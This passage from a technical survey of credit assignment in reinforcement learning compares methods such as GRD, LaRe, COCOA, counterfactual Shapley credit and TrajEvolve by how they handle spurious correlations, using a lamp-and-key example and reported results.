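The penalty lowers P most strongly for links that are already improbable. Its push on a link is proportional to 1 − P, so it is 90 times stronger at a probability of 0.1 than at 0.99. If the lamp's link becomes nearly certain early in training, the penalty will hardly weaken it afterwards.

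GRD also gives the policy only the parts of the state that affect the learned reward, either directly or through later states.

### What the identifiability proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues state that the recorded states, actions and returns are enough to identify the reward function, the masks and how the environment responds to actions. They assume that there are no hidden confounders, that the causal structure stays the same over time, and that independent noise is added to each reward and each part of the next state. In the proof, they also write the reward as a weighted sum of basis functions.

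The other main assumption is *faithfulness*, which means that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so. This excludes the hardest version of the lamp problem, in which the lamp and the key always occur together. In that case, once we know that the lamp is on, the key gives no further information about the return, even though it causes the return. This independence violates faithfulness because it comes from the data rather than the causal structure.

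The proof finds the weights by least squares with a penalty on large weights. As with Efroni and colleagues' estimate, the penalty guarantees a unique solution, but that solution may not be the true reward. The claim is also too strong for environments without chance events, where the returns cannot rule out potential shaping.

### When a mask keeps the lamp

With accurate inputs and the original 100 episodes, the lamp adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the key, so even a small penalty should remove the lamp. This changes when the key's sensor is unreliable. The table shows the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of the return for each set of inputs the mask lets through.

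| Episodes in which the sensor is wrong | Lamp only | Sensor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| 20% | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At an error rate of 10%, the key's sensor and the lamp both improve the prediction, so a weak penalty keeps both. A stronger penalty removes one, but nothing in the data favors the key's sensor. At 20%, a penalty strong enough to remove one input removes the key's sensor and keeps the lamp. A sparsity penalty removes inputs that add little to the prediction, and a confounded input can add more than a poorly measured cause.

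A mask also cannot correct the wrong use of a necessary input, such as the spoon's position in Tien and colleagues' feeding task.

### How well GRD worked

Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. The agent received only the total score at the end of each episode. They compared GRD with uniform averaging and two versions of RRD, one of which removes the penalty on uneven rewards. GRD had the highest average return on all eight tasks. It reached about 15,000 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative, and 6,500 on the four-legged Ant, compared with 6,000.

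Some of this advantage came from the policy's smaller input. The same reward method performed worse on every task when the policy received the full state. The other methods also gave their policies the full state, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a better reward.

An experiment on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, tests the reward masks more directly by varying only the penalty on links from the state to the reward.

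| Penalty weight | State inputs linked to the reward at the end | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 159 ± 25 |
| 0.000003 | 50% | 220 ± 102 |
| 0.000005 | 66% | 262 ± 94 |
| 0.00005 | 17% | 158 ± 90 |

A moderate penalty helped, but a strong one removed the benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty left too few inputs to represent the agent's real goal, which would also misplace credit.

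These results are noisy, and they do not show that removing irrelevant inputs caused the improvement. The best setting kept more inputs than the second best. The main experiments used a much weaker penalty on Swimmer, 0.0000001, and the structure the researchers plotted for this task links every part of the state to the reward. They argue that this is plausible because any movement of the robot's body can change its position. So GRD's good result on Swimmer in the main comparison probably did not depend on removing any part of the state from the reward.

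Ant is a clearer case because 84 of the 111 numbers in its state are unused. GRD's learned masks mostly cut the links from these inputs to the reward. However, an unused input is much easier to reject than the lamp, since nothing makes it correlate with success.

The researchers also added random noise to the unused inputs while running the trained Ant policies. GRD's policy does not receive those inputs, so its performance did not change, while the other methods' performance fell. The reward model is not used after training, so this test cannot show which features the reward model relied on. Even an agent trained on a perfect reward could perform worse with the noise if its policy network had never learned to ignore those inputs.

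Zhang and colleagues list confounders, rewards that change over time, and partially observable states as limitations. They did not add a correlated but irrelevant feature to test whether the masks would remove it.

### Factors proposed by a language model

People often know which features matter before they collect any data. *Latent Reward* gets this knowledge from a language model. Its method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state and action. GPT-4o writes a short program φ(s, a) that computes a few *factors* relevant to performance, such as the height of a robot's torso. It writes five versions and merges them into one, which LaRe tests on random states to check that it runs.

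A neural network f then learns a reward f(φ(s, a)) from the factors by least squares. The reward can therefore depend only on the factors the language model produced, and fitting to the returns determines how it depends on them. If the factors leave out the lamp and contain nothing that reveals it, the lamp cannot receive credit even if it always occurs with the key. The paper describes a similar case, in which a light switch is easier to reach than a hidden button that opens a door. Many successful episodes then have the light on, and earlier methods may reward it. The researchers use this case as motivation but did not test it.

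The programs can greatly reduce the number of inputs. In the task where a humanoid has to stand up, the state contains 376 numbers, and the programs computed 5.6 factors on average. The average correlation with the true reward was 0.49 for the factors and 0.20 for the original inputs.

A smaller set of inputs also tightens the theoretical bound on regret. Efroni and colleagues' bound grows with the number of state-action pairs, SA. The paper replaces SA with the number of distinct factor values, which is smaller if the program gives many pairs the same values. This requires the true reward to be a function of the factors. If the program omits something the reward depends on, such as the key, more data cannot correct the learned reward.

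LaRe has more direct evidence about credit than GRD because the researchers measured the average absolute difference between the learned and true per-step rewards.

| Task | LaRe | Least squares on the full state | RRD without its variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.7 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

This measure would also count harmless potential shaping as an error, but the differences are large. Agents trained with LaRe also outperformed those trained with the other return-decomposition methods on all four robot tasks, and on some tasks matched or beat agents trained on the true reward.

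However, LaRe's prompt gave it information that the other methods lacked. For the humanoid, the prompt included the goals of standing up, staying standing and avoiding excessive torque, which are close to the terms of the true reward. GPT-4o might also have already known the standard tasks, so the researchers invented one in which three agents have to form the largest possible triangle without hitting obstacles. LaRe again did better than the alternatives, which suggests that a description of a new task can be enough for LaRe to work well.

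The language model can also propose features that accompany success without being part of the score. For the humanoid, it proposed small joint angles and slow joint movements as signs of stability. The researchers regard these additions as a strength and use them to explain why LaRe sometimes beats the true reward. But a robot that stands well may also tend to move slowly, and the learned reward could then favor slow movement itself. The method could not detect this from the returns if the two always occurred together.

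A factor may not measure what the language model intended. In the paper's example program, the factor for an upright torso is 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of four numbers that describe the torso's orientation. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so the factor is highest when one of them is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The intended orientation meets this condition, but so does a half turn from it about any of the three axes, so an upside-down torso can score as high as an upright one. LaRe's check would not catch this, because it tests only whether the program runs. The fit can still give a useless factor little weight, which may be why LaRe did better than a version in which the language model wrote the whole reward function.

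### Would the reward have come anyway?

Instead of choosing features in advance, a method can ask whether a different action would have led to the same reward. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) made this the title of their paper, *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* Their method, COCOA, compares how likely an outcome u is after action a with how likely it is on average under the policy:

w(a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1.

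If the action makes no difference to the outcome, w is zero. The method multiplies w by the reward to get the action's contribution.

The result depends on what counts as the outcome. An older method, hindsight credit assignment, uses the state in which the agent receives the reward as the outcome. Suppose a policy switches on the lamp half the time and, independently, picks up the key half the time, and the final state records whether each happened. The table shows w for switching on the lamp.

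| Outcome | Chance if the lamp is switched on | Chance on average | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Final state with the key and the lamp on | 0.5 | 0.25 | +1 |
| Final state with the key and the lamp off | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The lamp gets no credit when the outcome is the return, but when the outcome is the final state, it gets full credit in an episode that ends with the key and a lit lamp. The agent had to switch on the lamp to reach that exact state, but not to earn the reward. These spurious contributions cancel on average, so they make learning noisy but don't push the agent towards the lamp. Meulemans and colleagues therefore measure contributions to the reward itself, or to a learned summary of what produced it.

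COCOA answers the counterfactual question using probabilities estimated from observed episodes, without intervening. This works if the state includes everything that influences both the action and the outcome. It could fail on stored episodes from a mixture of skilled and unskilled policies, because skill is then a hidden confounder. In the original lamp-and-key data, the chance of success is 0.9 with the lamp on and 0.5 overall, so w is 0.9/0.5 − 1 = +0.8, and the lamp receives credit again.

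### Replacing actions in a recorded episode

A simulator can carry out the intervention. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* starts with a recorded episode whose return is Y. It picks a set of steps Z, replaces their actions with draws from a *baseline policy*, and simulates what would have happened. If the new return is Y_Z, the effect of the original actions is

f(Z) = Y − Y_Z.

The simulation reuses the recorded rewards and chance events while the states and actions match the original episode, so luck that the two versions share cancels in the difference. After the two versions diverge, the simulator draws new chance events, and the current policy chooses the actions at steps outside Z.

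When several actions work together, their joint effect has to be divided among them. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, replaces the actions one at a time in every possible order and credits each action with its average effect. In the earlier two-step example, a₁ followed by a₄ returns 3, and every other combination returns 1. Suppose the baseline policy always chooses a₂ and a₃. Replacing either action first lowers the return from 3 to 1, and then replacing the other changes nothing. Each action comes first in half of the orders, so each receives a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, the difference between the episode's return and the baseline's.

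In the lamp-and-key task, replacing the lamp action never changes the return, so the lamp action gets zero credit. This holds even if the lamp and key actions always occurred together in the data, because the simulation can replace one without the other.

The paper compares its method with earlier ones on a task that separates skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the return is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the return, whatever the last action is. According to the paper, only the new method and the advantage gave the last action on the luck branch zero credit. Only the new method gave the first action more credit in a successful skill episode than in a luck episode.

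Under a random policy, both branches return 0.5 on average, so neither first action is better. Shapley credit for the first action is +0.125 in a successful skill episode and −0.125 in a failed one, while the last action gets +0.375 or −0.375. The first action's credit averages zero on both branches, as does its advantage. The higher credit in successful skill episodes therefore explains individual successes, and it does not mean that the advantage misestimates which branch is better for the current policy.

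The researchers also trained agents on a 100-step version of the task, with 50 runs per setting. Without added noise in the rewards, several earlier methods matched or beat the new one. With added noise of standard deviation 3, the new method succeeded most often. This shows that comparing an episode with its own altered copy can reduce noise, but the experiment did not test a misleading correlation between a feature and the return.

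A step's credit also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In a small grid, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, which it did in a 13-step episode. Compared with random actions, nearly every step received similar credit, because a random agent would probably have got each one wrong. Compared with a baseline that walks towards the goal but ignores walls, picking up the key and opening the door still received credit, but the steps after the door received almost none. A step that the task requires can therefore get zero credit because the baseline would have taken it too.

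Exact Shapley values would require a simulation for every possible set of steps, or about 10³⁰ sets for 100 steps, so the method samples sets instead. In the noisy task it used one extra simulation per episode. This doubled the environment steps per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it used fewer steps in total. In another task, where a chain of up to 25 steps must all be correct, it used 16 extra simulations per episode. It needed fewer episodes than the alternatives but did not reduce the total amount of simulation. The simulator also has to continue from states that the recorded episode never visited, which is rarely possible with a physical robot or a human user.

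### Deleting steps and replaying the rest

For language-model agents, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use a simpler intervention. They delete a step from a successful episode, replay the remaining actions and check whether the task still succeeds. Deleting one step can make later ones impossible, so the procedure works as follows:

1. Delete step t, along with any later actions that are no longer possible without it.
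2. Replay the rest of the episode from the start.
3. If the task still succeeds, label all the deleted steps redundant and leave them out of every later test.
4. If it fails, label step t necessary and put the deleted steps back.
5. Move on to the next step that has no label.

In one example, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It first goes to two drawers and opens them, without finding the knife. It then takes the knife from a countertop, cleans it at the sink and carries it to the table. If the visit to a drawer is deleted, the agent can't open that drawer, but the task still succeeds, so all four drawer steps are redundant. Deleting any of the other six steps makes the task fail.

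The order of testing matters because a redundant step can make another one look necessary. Suppose the agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, walks back and takes some clothes from the cabinet. If we delete only the walk back, the agent stays in the wrong room and fails. The procedure tests the walk to the bathroom first. Once it has deleted that step, the walk back is no longer needed either.

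The result can also depend arbitrarily on the order of checking. If an agent collects two keys and either would open the door, the first key checked is judged redundant, and the second is then judged necessary. Shapley values could instead divide the credit between the keys.

A bigger limitation is that the replay keeps the later actions fixed, while the earlier definition of a spurious feature lets the policy respond after the intervention. A real agent might need the information from one step to choose the next, but replaying a recorded action does not require it. Wen and colleagues recognise this problem for actions that only gather information, such as examining an object, and label all of them necessary by default. However, their procedure tests opening a drawer as an ordinary action, even though it also provides information. Searching the drawers was redundant in hindsight because the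 knife was elsewhere, but an agent that did not know this may have been right to look.

The training reward for a successful episode is lower when more of its steps are redundant, and each necessary step receives a bonus. Failed episodes can't be labelled by replay, so a small language model trained on the labelled successes predicts where a failure began. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, its predictions matched the replay labels 95% of the time on successful episodes and another language model's judgement 85% of the time on failed ones. In WebShop, the figures were 88% and 77%.

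Wen and colleagues also remove the redundant steps from successful episodes, repair some failed ones and train the agent on the edited episodes. The table shows success rates for an agent with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every step (GRPO) | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| Comparison of actions taken in the same state (GiGPO) | 86.7% | 67.2% |
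| TrajEvolve | 92.2% | 71.9% |

Successful episodes in ALFWorld also took fewer steps, 7.9 compared with 8.8 for GiGPO. But removing the edited episodes from training reduced performance more than removing the credit for individual steps did. The success rates therefore partly reflect better training examples rather than correct credit alone.

The method took about 1.5 times as long per training step as GRPO. Replaying actions needs no computation by the language model, and many replays can run at once. But the environment must respond the same way each time, and the agent must first succeed at the task. If the environment changes between replays, a failure after deleting a step may be unrelated to that step.

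### Experiments that separate correlated features

An agent that cannot return to an earlier state can still try new combinations of actions. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) train an agent to do this deliberately. They learn a causal model of the environment, reward the agent for interventions that could reveal errors in the model, and use the resulting data to correct it. In a grid world, this produced better causal models than data from a random policy or from a policy trained on the task's own reward.

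In the lamp-and-key task, such an agent would switch on the lamp without picking up the key, whereas ordinary refitting separates the two features only by chance. Efroni and colleagues' bonus for uncertain policies has a similar effect, but its aim is to earn a high return while learning, not to test a causal model. Deliberate experiments can be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator, and they cannot separate features that the agent cannot control independently.

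With written responses, the intervention can be an edit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models for whole responses on two kinds of edited pairs. In one, a language model changes a feature that should affect quality, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the other, the responses differ mainly in irrelevant features, and the pair is labeled a tie. A tie between a long and a short response of equal quality pushes their scores together, which reduces any reward for length. The method needs a language model that can identify the features that matter and change them without changing much else. It corrects the score of the whole response but does not divide that score among steps.

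### What each remedy adds to the returns

Each of these methods relies on information that a set of recorded returns does not contain.

| Method | What it needs besides returns | How credit can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRD | Accurate inputs for every cause, and no hidden confounder | The mask keeps a correlate of a poorly measured cause |
| LaRe | A description of the goal and the meaning of each input | The language model omits a cause or proposes a mere correlate |
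| COCOA | A state that records what influenced both action and outcome | A hidden confounder changes the estimated probabilities |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | A simulator that can continue from any state, and a baseline policy | Too few simulations give noisy credit |
| TrajEvolve | A successful episode, resets and identical responses on replay | A useful search counts as redundant in hindsight |
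| Volodin and colleagues' experiments | New episodes in which the agent can separate the features | The agent cannot control the features independently |
| Edited responses | A language model that can change one feature at a time | An edit changes quality and style together |
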